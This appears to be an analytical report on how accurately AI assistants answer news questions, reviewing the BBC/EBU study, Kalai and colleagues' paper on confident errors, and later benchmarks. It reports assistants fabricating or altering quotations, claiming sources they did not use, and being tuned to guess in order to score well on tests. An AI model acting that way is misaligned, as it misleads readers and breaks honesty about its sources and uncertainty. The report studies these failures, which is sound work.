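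The false statements start in the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues compare writing valid statements with the easier task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. They show that, under certain conditions, a model's rate of false statements will be at least about twice its error rate when sorting a set in which half the statements are invalid. Sorting is easy when there is a pattern to learn, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, and each person has 364 wrong dates that look just as likely as the right one. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Much the same applies to a detail that only one local reporter had.

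Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. But developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A student taking such an exam would fill in every blank. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

Their remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the rule in the question. The tester picks a confidence threshold, *t*, and deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is

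*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

"I don't know" scores zero, so answering pays only when this is above zero, which happens exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The paper gives 2, apparently by mistake. With a penalty of 2, guessing would pay at any confidence above two-thirds.)

Suppose an assistant finds conflicting reports of an earthquake's death toll and has a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. Over 100 such questions, it would get 60 right and 40 wrong. It would score 60 points with no penalty for wrong answers, but −60 (60 − 120) with the 3-point penalty, so it would do better to answer "I don't know" every time.

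| Chance of being right | Score on 100 questions, no penalty | Score on 100 questions, 3-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | −60 |
| 75% | 75 | 0 |
| 90% | 90 | 60 |
| "I don't know" every time | 0 | 0 |

Searching the web reduces false statements, but the usual scoring still rewards a model for guessing whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

The BBC and EBU cite this paper in their study, and some of their evidence fits it. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions. The BBC and EBU also cite NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard found that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live web search.

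The paper helps the companies by treating confident errors as an engineering problem with a known cause and a possible fix. It also spreads the blame, because a developer that trains its model to answer "I don't know" may drop in the public rankings while its rivals' models keep guessing. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the main tests to change. But the companies decide which scores to pursue, and any of them could accept a lower ranking in return for fewer false answers, so campaigners could reasonably read the paper as an admission.

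The remedy works only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. When Finland's Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they hadn't been, and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. Two astronauts had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of a planned eight days. If the model had assigned its answer a high probability, a penalty for errors wouldn't have prevented it. A penalty on factual errors also wouldn't do much about wrong links or satire presented as news, which are failures of sourcing.

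Somebody also has to choose the threshold. A high one makes sense for a death toll, but using it for every question would produce a lot of "I don't know", and users who came for a quick answer might leave. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match the penalty for an error to the harm it would do, since the harm depends on the question and on who is asking.

### What Google changed in 2026

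In October 2026 Google changed how it displays sources in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. *More ways to connect with the web from Search* (Budaraju, 2026) announced clearer links and more context about sources. Google is adding more links within the text of both products and bringing its carousels on developing topics to more regions and languages (Gangwar, *Google is making it easier for you to find the websites*, 2026). Links will also appear higher up (Deccan Chronicle, *Google Boosts News And Link Visibility in AI Mode*, 2026). In AI Mode, Google is testing clickable profiles of publishers and creators (Abu-Fadel, *Google adds more inline links across AI Search*, 2026).

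These changes partly address SVT's complaint, since a reader is more likely to open a link beside a claim than one in a list at the end. They don't make the claim itself more accurate, and they don't help if the link goes to the wrong page. They also apply to different products from the Gemini assistant, which the broadcasters tested. The BBC and EBU had considered including AI Overviews but found that Google often didn't show them for current news questions, and AI Mode wasn't yet available outside the United States. The new links are therefore not evidence that Gemini's sourcing has been fixed, and the study didn't measure how well AI Mode handles news.

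Google's policy paper, as Brooker reports, also said that the company was piloting partnerships with websites that contribute to the "freshness and factuality" of AI responses. This is close to the campaigners' own view that assistants depend on good reporting, and it suggests that Google sees a reason to offer publishers something for a steady supply of new facts, even if nobody owns those facts.

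## What the BBC/EBU study measured and found

The campaigners' main evidence on accuracy is the BBC/EBU study, and people quote its finding that 45 per cent of answers had at least one significant issue. Advanced Television repeated the figure as late as July 2026, but the broadcasters had collected the answers in May and June 2025, so it doesn't describe current assistants.

The 45 per cent figure counts sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies, so it is easy to misread as the share of answers that were false. Leaving direct quotes aside, the journalists found no factual inaccuracy in 1,364 of the 2,709 answers, or half. They found a significant inaccuracy in 464, or 17 per cent. Most of the gap between 17 and 45 per cent comes from how the assistants cited their sources, and one assistant accounts for a lot of it.

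### The BBC's first test

The broadcasters took most of their method from the BBC's December 2024 test. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that the BBC asked the same four assistants 100 questions and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. BBC journalists who knew the topics then rated the answers and found significant issues in 51 per cent and at least some issues in about nine out of ten.

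A few of the errors could have affected what a reader did next. Gemini said the National Health Service (NHS) advises smokers who want to quit to use methods other than vaping, but the NHS recommends vaping to them. Copilot gave a figure for the number of prisoners released early in Britain that was wrong by a factor of three. When the BBC asked Copilot for the latest on the Scottish independence debate, it relied entirely on a BBC live page from 2022.

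Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19 per cent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. In 62 answers that quoted its articles, the BBC also found eight quotes that the assistant had altered or that weren't in the article.

Pete Archer told Borchardt that none of the four assistants was much better or worse than the others, which suggested to him a problem with the underlying technology. The BBC's results fit this only loosely, since Gemini had significant issues in more than 60 per cent of its answers and Perplexity in just over 40 per cent. Archer wanted to repeat the test with other newsrooms to find out whether the assistants changed over time and whether they did worse in smaller languages. The larger study partly answered the first question but provided very little evidence on the second.

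### How the larger study worked

The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries and worked in 14 languages. The organisers started with a long list of questions that people had typed into search engines and kept the 30 that the most broadcasters had covered, such as "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?". Four broadcasters asked these core questions in English and the other 18 translated them.

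Finland's Yle did the exercise twice, in Finnish and in Swedish, so there were 23 sets of ratings. With 30 questions and four assistants, these could have covered 2,760 answers, but refusals, failed attempts and absent journalists reduced the total to 2,709. Some broadcasters also asked "custom" questions about their own country's news, which produced another 353 answers. The BBC and EBU include these in their figure of more than 3,000 answers, but not in the headline percentages.

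The broadcasters used the free version of each assistant with its default settings. The default models were then GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. Copilot and Perplexity did not let free users choose a model. The broadcasters entered each question in a new chat, after a prefix such as "Use NPR sources where possible."

According to the BBC and EBU, 271 journalists from the broadcasters evaluated the answers in June and July without seeing which assistant had written each one. Their instructions were to judge each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so that an answer couldn't fail because of later developments.

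For each criterion, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". On accuracy, for example, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that wouldn't materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. An answer with a significant issue on any criterion counted towards the 45 per cent.

| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with significant issues | Range between broadcasters |
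|---|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the sources supported the claims | 31% | 14–51% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts and direct quotes were right | 20% | 8–40% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert would get enough facts and viewpoints to understand the answer | 14% | 4–24% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer made clear which was which | 6% | 1–17% |
| Editorialisation | Whether the assistant added judgements that seemed to come from the broadcaster | 6% | 2–15% |
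| Any of these | | 45% | 26–67% |

The editorialisation figure covers only the 2,221 answers that used a participating broadcaster's content or claimed to. The figures for the five criteria add up to far more than 45 per cent because many answers failed on several. When lesser issues are included, 81 per cent of the answers had a problem.

### Two popes and a bin strike

ChatGPT and Gemini both gave the wrong answer to a simple question, "Who is the Pope?" At the end of May 2025, when Leo XIV was already in office, ChatGPT told Yle in Swedish that Francis was the current leader of the Catholic Church, and listed the Wikipedia page about Yle as one of its sources. Gemini told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the Pope was Francis, and suggested searching the NOS website for "Pope Francis" to learn more.

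Copilot gave NOS the oddest of these answers. It said that the current pope was Francis and also that he had died on 21 April, and it cited the same Wikipedia page for both claims. Copilot had evidently found the fact that should have corrected its answer. An answer can therefore be wrong even when the search finds the right information, perhaps because what the model learned in training outweighs the retrieved text.

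Most readers would catch that mistake, but they would have much more trouble spotting the errors in what Perplexity told the BBC about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Its answer included three quotations. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it quoted Sharon Graham, the general secretary of the Unite union, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, her words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The other two quotations, one attributed to Unite and one to a spokesperson for Birmingham City Council, weren't in the cited articles, and the BBC couldn't find them anywhere else.

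Graham's quotation keeps her meaning but loses her tone, and a union leader in the middle of a strike presumably chose the word "savage" deliberately. The council's statement is worse, because it appears to attribute words to an official who never said them. A reader can't tell the softened quotation from the invented one without opening the articles. The question was one of the BBC's custom questions, so it doesn't count towards the headline figures. Of the core answers, 1,053 contained direct quotes, and 12 per cent of those had significant issues with the quotes.

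### Hard questions and easy ones

The BBC and EBU also published the questions that caused the most and the fewest problems. These figures leave out sourcing problems, so they measure how often the content of the answer was seriously deficient.

| Subject of the hardest questions | Significant issues | Subject of the easiest questions | Significant issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump was starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
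| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's origins | 14% |
| Reasons for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | The NASA astronauts' long stay in space | 16% |
| Trump's method for setting tariffs | 46% | Zelensky's avoidance of suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's wish to buy Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is easing | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

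Each question had only about 90 answers, so a difference of a few points between two questions could easily be chance. The difference between the two halves of the table is far too large to be explained that way.

The earthquake had happened about two months before the test, but assistants still had trouble with it because reports from the first days remained online beside later ones. Several mentioned a US Geological Survey estimate of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Gemini told Spain's RTVE that the agency had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000". RTVE pointed out that the estimate came from a forecasting model that gave a 35 per cent chance of a toll in that range. Gemini mentioned neither the model nor the odds, so a reader couldn't tell how uncertain the estimate had been.

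The tariffs question was hard for a different reason. An assistant could match its source almost word for word and still present a disputed claim as fact. Copilot stated as fact to Radio-Canada that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, and several economists had rejected it.

Problems with answers to easy questions are in some ways more worrying. Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU is a matter of fact, and the answer hadn't changed in years, yet nearly one in five answers had a significant issue unrelated to sourcing. The issue wasn't necessarily a wrong yes or no. Perplexity correctly told Germany's ZDF that Türkiye had not met the criteria for membership, but it said this in a quotation it had altered.

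These figures also give a rough estimate of the share of answers that failed on something other than sourcing. The six hardest questions average 44 per cent and the six easiest 15 per cent. The other 18 must lie between 18 per cent (the highest of the easiest six) and 38 per cent (the lowest of the hardest six). Since every question had about the same number of answers, the overall share must be between 23 and 35 per cent. This range is more useful than the 45 per cent figure for readers who care whether an answer is right and complete, and not much about its links.

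### How much of the 45 per cent is Gemini

The four assistants did not do equally badly.

| Answers with significant issues | Gemini | Copilot | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 76% | 37% | 36% | 30% |
| Sourcing | 72% | 15% | 24% | 15% |
| Facts (without direct quotes) | 14% | 18% | 20% | 16% |
| Direct quotes (of answers that had any) | 20% | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Context | 13% | 23% | 10% | 10% |

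Each assistant gave about a quarter of the answers, and 2,034 remain when Gemini's are excluded. About 698 of these, or 34 per cent, had a significant issue (roughly 250 from Copilot, 244 from ChatGPT and 204 from Perplexity). That is about 11 points below the headline figure, which includes Gemini. Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with significant sourcing issues even more, from 31 to 18 per cent.

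The sourcing category covers both links that don't support the claim and answers with no direct source, meaning no link to a specific page. Gemini gave no direct source in 42 per cent of its answers. Such an answer could be correct in every detail and still count towards the 45 per cent.

Gemini also often named an outlet without showing that it had used it, with phrases like "according to RTVE and other sources". The evaluators noted incorrect or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54 per cent of its answers and in no more than 4 per cent of any other assistant's. One of its answers to NPR included the phrase "drawing from NPR sources" and then listed 11 sources, none of them from NPR.

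Gemini did slightly better than the other three on plain facts, though. It ranked worst in the study mainly because it often failed to show where its statements came from. It was also the worst at quoting. When faulty quotes are counted as inaccuracies, as the BBC and EBU do, all four assistants score between 18 and 22 per cent. Archer's suspicion that the technology has a shared weakness fits these accuracy figures better than it fitted the BBC's first results.

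Gemini still belongs in the average, because many people use it and a news answer that nobody can check is a poor one. But the average weights all assistants equally, however many people use each. Someone who used only ChatGPT for news in mid-2025 would have faced a rate closer to ChatGPT's 36 per cent.

The breakdown also shows that the EBU overstated the finding in its press release headline, which said that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time". A correct answer without a link doesn't misrepresent anything. A more accurate headline could have used the 15 per cent of answers drawing on a broadcaster's content that got it significantly wrong, which is still about one in seven.

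### Whether the assistants had improved

The 51 per cent from the BBC's first test and the 45 per cent from the larger study do not show a trend, because the first test covered one broadcaster in one language and the larger study covered 22 broadcasters in 14 languages. People do confuse the two figures. For example, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), a paper that tests chatbots on emerging news, attributes the 51 per cent to the BBC/EBU study.

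A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's answers from each round, 362 from the first and 237 from the second. The second group includes custom questions, which the BBC and EBU added to make the sample bigger. In this comparison, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 to 37 per cent.

Samples of this size leave a fair amount of room for luck. If each group were a random sample, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference would be

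1.96 × √(0.51 × 0.49/362 + 0.37 × 0.63/237) ≈ 0.08

or 8 points either way. The real improvement could then have been anything from 6 to 22 points. The true margin is probably a bit wider, because the four assistants answered the same questions and a hard question would have hurt all of them together. Still, it is unlikely that the whole improvement was chance.

The results on individual criteria are less clear. The share of responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent, but the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so accuracy may not have improved. The improvement is more certain for context, where the share fell from 22 to 13 per cent, and for distinguishing opinion from fact, where it fell from 12 to 3 per cent. The share with significant sourcing problems fell from 27 to 10 per cent for Copilot but stayed at about 47 per cent for Gemini.

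The BBC's switch from paid versions (ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro and Perplexity Pro) to free ones may have hidden some of the progress, and the accuracy results offer some support for this. Gemini, the only assistant the BBC hadn't moved from a paid version, improved the most, from 46 to 25 per cent. ChatGPT and Perplexity didn't improve, though ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, so there was little reason to expect it to. But Copilot improved despite the switch, and with fewer than 100 answers per assistant in each round, it would be rash to read much into any one of these changes.

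But the second round had fewer fast-moving stories, so some of the 14 points may reflect easier questions. The size of this effect is unknown because the BBC didn't ask the new versions the old questions.

### How far to trust the figures

The ratings may have been biased because the journalists were judging how AI products had treated their own employers' work, and those employers had a stake in the result. In its version of the EBU's press release, Belgium's VRT said the study confirmed its decision to restrict AI assistants' access to its news. Deutsche Welle used its release on the study to ask for a fair share of the money. According to NPR's *Global study on news integrity in AI assistants shows need for safeguards* (2025), its reviewers were 14 members of the editorial staff who had volunteered. Volunteers may have stronger views about AI than their colleagues.

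This would tend to push the figures up even if nobody was dishonest, because so much depends on where a journalist draws the line between "some" and "significant" issues. Another 36 per cent of the answers had only lesser issues. If stricter journalists had rated one in ten of those as significant, the headline figure would have been about 49 per cent, and more lenient journalists could just as easily have lowered it.

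Hiding the assistants' names makes it harder for the journalists to favour one over another, but it doesn't prevent bias from a general dislike of chatbots. The journalists could probably still guess some of the names. Perplexity's long lists of links were distinctive, and one Copilot answer to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF cited a search page on Bing, which Microsoft owns along with Copilot.

There is still a good argument for using these journalists. A Czech reporter is more likely than an outsider to know that Czech law doesn't regulate surrogacy, and RTVE's staff knew what was actually in the earthquake forecast. Their expertise also raises the number of faults recorded, because it helps them find real faults that outsiders might miss.

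A bigger gap is that the study's methods appendix doesn't report how often two journalists agreed about the same answer. The organisers tried to make the ratings consistent by supplying written and video briefings, definitions of every rating, and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant". But without a measure of agreement, readers can't tell how well this worked.

Overly harsh and overly kind marks don't cancel out in the headline figure, because one bad mark out of five is enough for an answer to count as flawed. A small amount of noise in the individual ratings can therefore raise the figure quite a lot. If a journalist has a 3 per cent chance of wrongly marking down a flawless answer on each criterion, the chance of at least one wrong mark is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 per cent.

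The quality checks worked against this. Project teams at each broadcaster afterwards checked whether the evidence supported every significant issue the journalists had flagged, and the central team then reviewed the issues again. That should have removed many false alarms. The BBC and EBU don't describe a similar search for problems the journalists had missed in answers they rated clean, apart from a check that they had logged sourcing issues correctly. So the checking probably lowered the figures more than it raised them.

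The differences between broadcasters suggest that the ratings weren't fully consistent. Each set contained about 120 core answers. If the true rate were 45 per cent everywhere, chance alone would produce rates from roughly 36 to 54 per cent across 23 such sets, but the actual rates ranged from 26 to 67 per cent. Some of the variation may be real, because assistants may work better in some languages, or some broadcasters' websites may be easier to search. The BBC and EBU mention both possibilities, and add that the journalists may have applied the scale differently.

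Among the English-language broadcasters, DW (Deutsche Welle) reported significant issues in 53 per cent of the answers to its questions, compared with 37 per cent for the BBC. Language can't explain this 16-point gap, which is larger than one would expect from chance. The two broadcasters' rates of accuracy issues were close, at 29 and 25 per cent, so most of the gap must come from the other criteria, where ratings depend more on judgement. It could also come from the BBC's custom questions, or from how well each assistant could find the two broadcasters' articles.

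For the same reason, the study supports only part of the EBU's claim that the problem exists "regardless of language or territory". The problem was certainly widespread, since even the broadcaster with the lowest rate found significant issues in a quarter of its answers, but it was not necessarily equally bad everywhere. For instance, assistants gave links more reliably in English. Only one of the BBC's 237 answers lacked a link to a specific page, whereas Gemini alone left out such links in around 280 of the core answers across all the broadcasters.

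The prefix is also unusual, since few people begin a question by asking for a particular broadcaster's reporting. It suited the organisers' aim of seeing what assistants did with their journalism, but it almost certainly raised the number of sourcing faults. The BBC and EBU themselves suspect that Gemini was responding to the prefix when it wrote phrases like "according to CBC News" above links to other sites. A user who never mentioned CBC would probably have seen much less of this.

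The prefix also led to some strange reasoning. The Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity to use its website, 1tv.ge, for the question about Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute. Perplexity found nothing about it there and concluded that, according to 1tv.ge, Musk had not given the salute. But the prefix also pointed the assistants towards professional newsrooms, and without it they might have used worse sources. So it isn't clear whether the prefix made the results for accuracy and context better or worse.

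The choice of questions probably made the assistants look better than they would in ordinary use. The organisers didn't consider difficulty when choosing the questions, and didn't try to trick the assistants. The list also included big international stories, which gave the assistants more material to draw on than a question about a local council or a story from that morning would.

The study also had only 30 core questions. The margin of error on the 45 per cent, about 2 points for 2,709 answers, is too small because it treats every answer as independent evidence, even though the assistants answered the same 30 questions repeatedly. A different 30 could easily have moved the result by several points. More questions like the one about the death toll in Myanmar would have raised it, and more like the one about the World Cup would have lowered it.

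## What tests since then have found

The EBU hoped to continue its research on a rolling basis, but no second round of the BBC/EBU study appears to have come out by December 2026. Other researchers have tested how chatbots handle news, each using their own questions and definition of a wrong answer. Their results range from about 95 per cent of answers correct to 90 per cent flawed. The newest models they name were current in May 2026, and no published test of news answers appears to cover the models released that autumn.

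### Details from the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, by Mirac Suzgun and seven colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tested whether chatbots could keep up with the day's news. On 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected the top stories from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Google's Gemini 3 Flash model wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day from each service's stories, 2,100 in total. Each question was about a detail from one article, such as when and where a Lamborghini had crashed in the Indian city of Kanpur. Six models from four companies answered every question with web search turned on.

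| Model | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These scores are good compared with those on an earlier weekly news quiz for AI systems. The best entrants on that quiz got about 60 per cent right in 2022 and a little over 80 per cent in 2024, though the questions were of a different kind. The models still differ widely. Gemini 3 Flash made one error in about 22 questions, and GPT-5 made one in about seven.

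But people don't ask an assistant about the news by offering it five possible answers. To find out how much the format helped, Suzgun and colleagues ran the questions from one day in April both with the options and without them. Accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 70 or 71 per cent, depending on which of three AI models did the marking. The share of wrong answers therefore more than doubled, from 13 per cent to about 29 per cent. Lucky guesses explain only part of this. If the models knew 71 per cent of the answers and picked at random on the rest, they would have scored

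0.71 + 0.29 × 0.2 ≈ 0.77

on multiple choice, which is 10 points below their actual result. The options must also have helped in other ways, perhaps by ruling out a wrong figure that the model had found or by giving it names to search for.

The marking was strict, because the right answer was whatever the BBC article said. One article said the border between India and Bangladesh was 2,500 miles long. A model that chose the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres, which is slightly longer, lost the point. Questions about a small local newspaper's reporting would probably have been harder, though, because other outlets also cover most big BBC stories. Gemini 3 Flash came first, but it also wrote the questions, so its tiny lead over Grok 4 means little.

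### Finding the right article

Most of the errors began with the search. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models sort the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39 per cent of them, the system had failed to find enough relevant material. In another 33 per cent, it had found material on the right subject that gave different details. For example, BBC Hindi reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant sailors. English-language shipping sources put the figure at 10 to 12 per cent, and models that found those sources gave the higher figure. Only 3 per cent of the errors came from misreading the right article.

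A reader who asked about Indian sailors might have been well served by the English-language figure, so some of these answers count as errors only because the test treated one article as the answer key. Even so, other evidence supports the finding that search matters most. On the North American questions, the models scored between 51 and 61 per cent with web search turned off and between 89 and 97 per cent with it on. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes another experiment, in which researchers gave models summaries of articles by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact and asked them to judge claims. The best setup scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, up from 0.27 without the summaries. The task was easy because a fact-check states whether the claim is true, but the models could evidently use good evidence once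 they had it.

Poor search results also seem to explain why every model did worst in Hindi. The models averaged 79 per cent in Hindi, compared with 89 to 91 per cent in the other five languages. They wrote fluent Hindi, and with search off they did about as well on Hindi questions as on English ones. Turning search on helped them much less in Hindi, where they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. How well search systems index a language's news seems to matter more than how many people speak it. Pete Archer of the BBC had wondered whether assistants did worse in smaller languages, but Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers.

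The Hindi gap may be smaller for people in India, because Suzgun and colleagues sent all their questions from servers in the United States, where search engines may favour English pages. BBC Hindi also runs more local stories, which are hard for the models in any language.

The finding about search seems to conflict with the BBC/EBU study, in which assistants often had a suitable source and still misreported it. The tests' different formats probably explain much of the conflict. A model that only has to pick out a date or a number has few chances to invent a quotation, drop an "according to the ministry" or present satire as fact. Lost qualifiers caused only 1.5 per cent of the errors in Suzgun and colleagues' test, but would probably cause more in ordinary answers, which run to several paragraphs.

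Models that linked more often were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 included a link in 98 per cent of its answers but came fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro linked least often and came third. With only six models, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship, but a link is not a reliable sign that an answer is right.

Claude and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC, which restricts AI crawlers, but they used other sources to correctly answer 90 and 85 per cent of the questions about its stories.

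### One false claim in a long answer

*NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) tested full written answers. The benchmark comes from Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. Its chief executive, Campbell Brown, used to run news partnerships at Meta. She hopes the benchmark will push AI companies to give news the priority they first gave to maths and coding (The Star, *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, 2026).

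Senior journalists, policy experts and intelligence professionals helped set standards for sources, factuality and neutrality. Other specialists applied the standards to sample answers, and the company then tuned AI judges to match their verdicts. In May 2026 four models answered 3,135 questions and prompts about politics and current events, about half taken from places where people discuss politics, such as Reddit. To check facts, software split each answer into separate claims, and an AI judge with web search marked each claim true or false. The judge was instructed to mark a claim false only if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

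| Model | Answers with a false claim | Claims per answer | Claims that were false | Answers judged neutral | Source quality (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 8.9% | 13.9 | 0.9% | 74.8% | 74.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.6% | 11.5 | 3.1% | 83.0% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.1% | 17.0 | 4.3% | 82.2% | 81.5 |
| Grok 4.3 | 42.9% | 19.0 | 3.6% | 70.1% | 73.7 |

Claude's results show how much depends on what the tester counts. Nearly 96 per cent of its claims were true, yet 41 per cent of its answers contained a false one. With 17 claims in an answer, each with a 4.3 per cent chance of being false, the chance of at least one false claim would be

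1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁷ ≈ 0.53

if the errors were independent. The actual share was lower, probably because errors bunched together in some answers. The same arithmetic favours short answers. Gemini's claims were false almost as often as Grok's, but far fewer of its answers contained an error, in part because it made fewer claims. Grok even had a lower rate of false claims than Claude, and still came last when Wilde and colleagues counted answers.

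Claude scored highest for source quality, but ChatGPT made the fewest errors. The source score depends on some debatable classifications. It penalises Al Jazeera as state-controlled media but exempts the BBC, NPR and Deutsche Welle on the grounds that they are editorially independent.

ChatGPT's lead on facts calls for some caution, because the AI judge that checked the claims ran partly on GPT-5.5, the model ChatGPT was using. If GPT-5.5 has a fact wrong, ChatGPT may state the error and the judge may mark it as true. Wilde and colleagues also estimate that about 15 per cent of the claims the judge marked false were neither false nor reasonably open to doubt, and a single wrong mark is enough to fail an answer.

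Human experts had trouble with this task too. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.83 when classifying sources and 0.72 when judging neutrality, but only 0.39 when deciding whether claims were true. They mostly agreed about the facts and disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard. For instance, they could reasonably differ on whether "most states" openly say that the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. The journalists in the BBC/EBU study faced similar decisions, so their accuracy ratings may also have varied quite a lot between raters.

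The neutrality standard mostly tested whether a model took sides on a contested subject. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* gives the example of two prompts, one saying that voter ID laws protect democracy and the other that they threaten it. ChatGPT agreed with both statements, and Grok took the right-wing position both times. Claude and Gemini discussed each statement without endorsing it. Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people can disagree about where neutrality ends, and they keep the full decision procedure private, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

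Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that 90 per cent of the test's answers on elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36 per cent contained a factual error, compared with an average of 29 per cent across all subjects. More than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources, so the 90 per cent, like the 45 per cent in the BBC/EBU study, isn't an error rate. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told The Star that it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data.

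### Questions built on a falsehood

People who ask about the news often misremember part of it. To test how chatbots handle such errors, Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about North American news. For example, the BBC had reported an estimate by the Center for Progressive Reform that the White House had started or completed 53 per cent of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government. The altered question attributed the estimate to the Heritage Foundation. A model that chose "53%" got no credit, because the correct choice was "insufficient information to answer".

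| Model | Correct answers to altered questions | False premises noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

The same models had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on the unaltered questions. GPT-5 did barely better than chance, which was 17 per cent with six options. But the format may exaggerate the danger to users. Claude noticed the false premise in 78 per cent of cases but often still chose the wrong option. In a normal conversation it might have told the user about the mistake, which would have been more useful than choosing any of the options. Suzgun and colleagues treat these results as suggestive, since the test used one method of altering questions, in one language.

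NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) examined full written answers and found better results. NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they asked six chatbots these questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude. On average, the chatbots debunked the story about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the claim that Ukraine had bombed the monastery.

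NPR also typed the questions into four search engines, Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the story uncritically. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines. The lenient standard for search engines strengthens this result, since one good link was enough to pass and a user might well have clicked on another. NPR had also taken part in the BBC/EBU study, so it had no obvious reason to favor chatbots.

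The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the summaries counted as failures gave useful context and links.

Some chatbot answers combined false information with warnings. Asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI also warned that no official source confirmed the claim, but the first warning came in the sixth paragraph. NPR didn't count such answers as successful.

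The chatbots probably did better here than in Suzgun and colleagues' test because they could look up the truth. Foreign propaganda attracts fact-checkers, and some of the stories were months old. By contrast, nobody had written an article explaining that an estimate about Project 2025 came from a different think tank. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has also found that AI tools give more inaccurate information when reliable sources are scarce and dubious ones are plentiful. Similarly, NPR noticed that Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones.

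Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this more directly by asking chatbots about false claims just before it published articles on them, and again afterwards. In the first five months of the trial, it recorded 39 major errors, 33 before publication and six after. For instance, Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all said that an AI-generated picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane was real, and all corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. In other cases the error remained. Grok stopped attributing a false quotation to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then said he wasn't the mayor.

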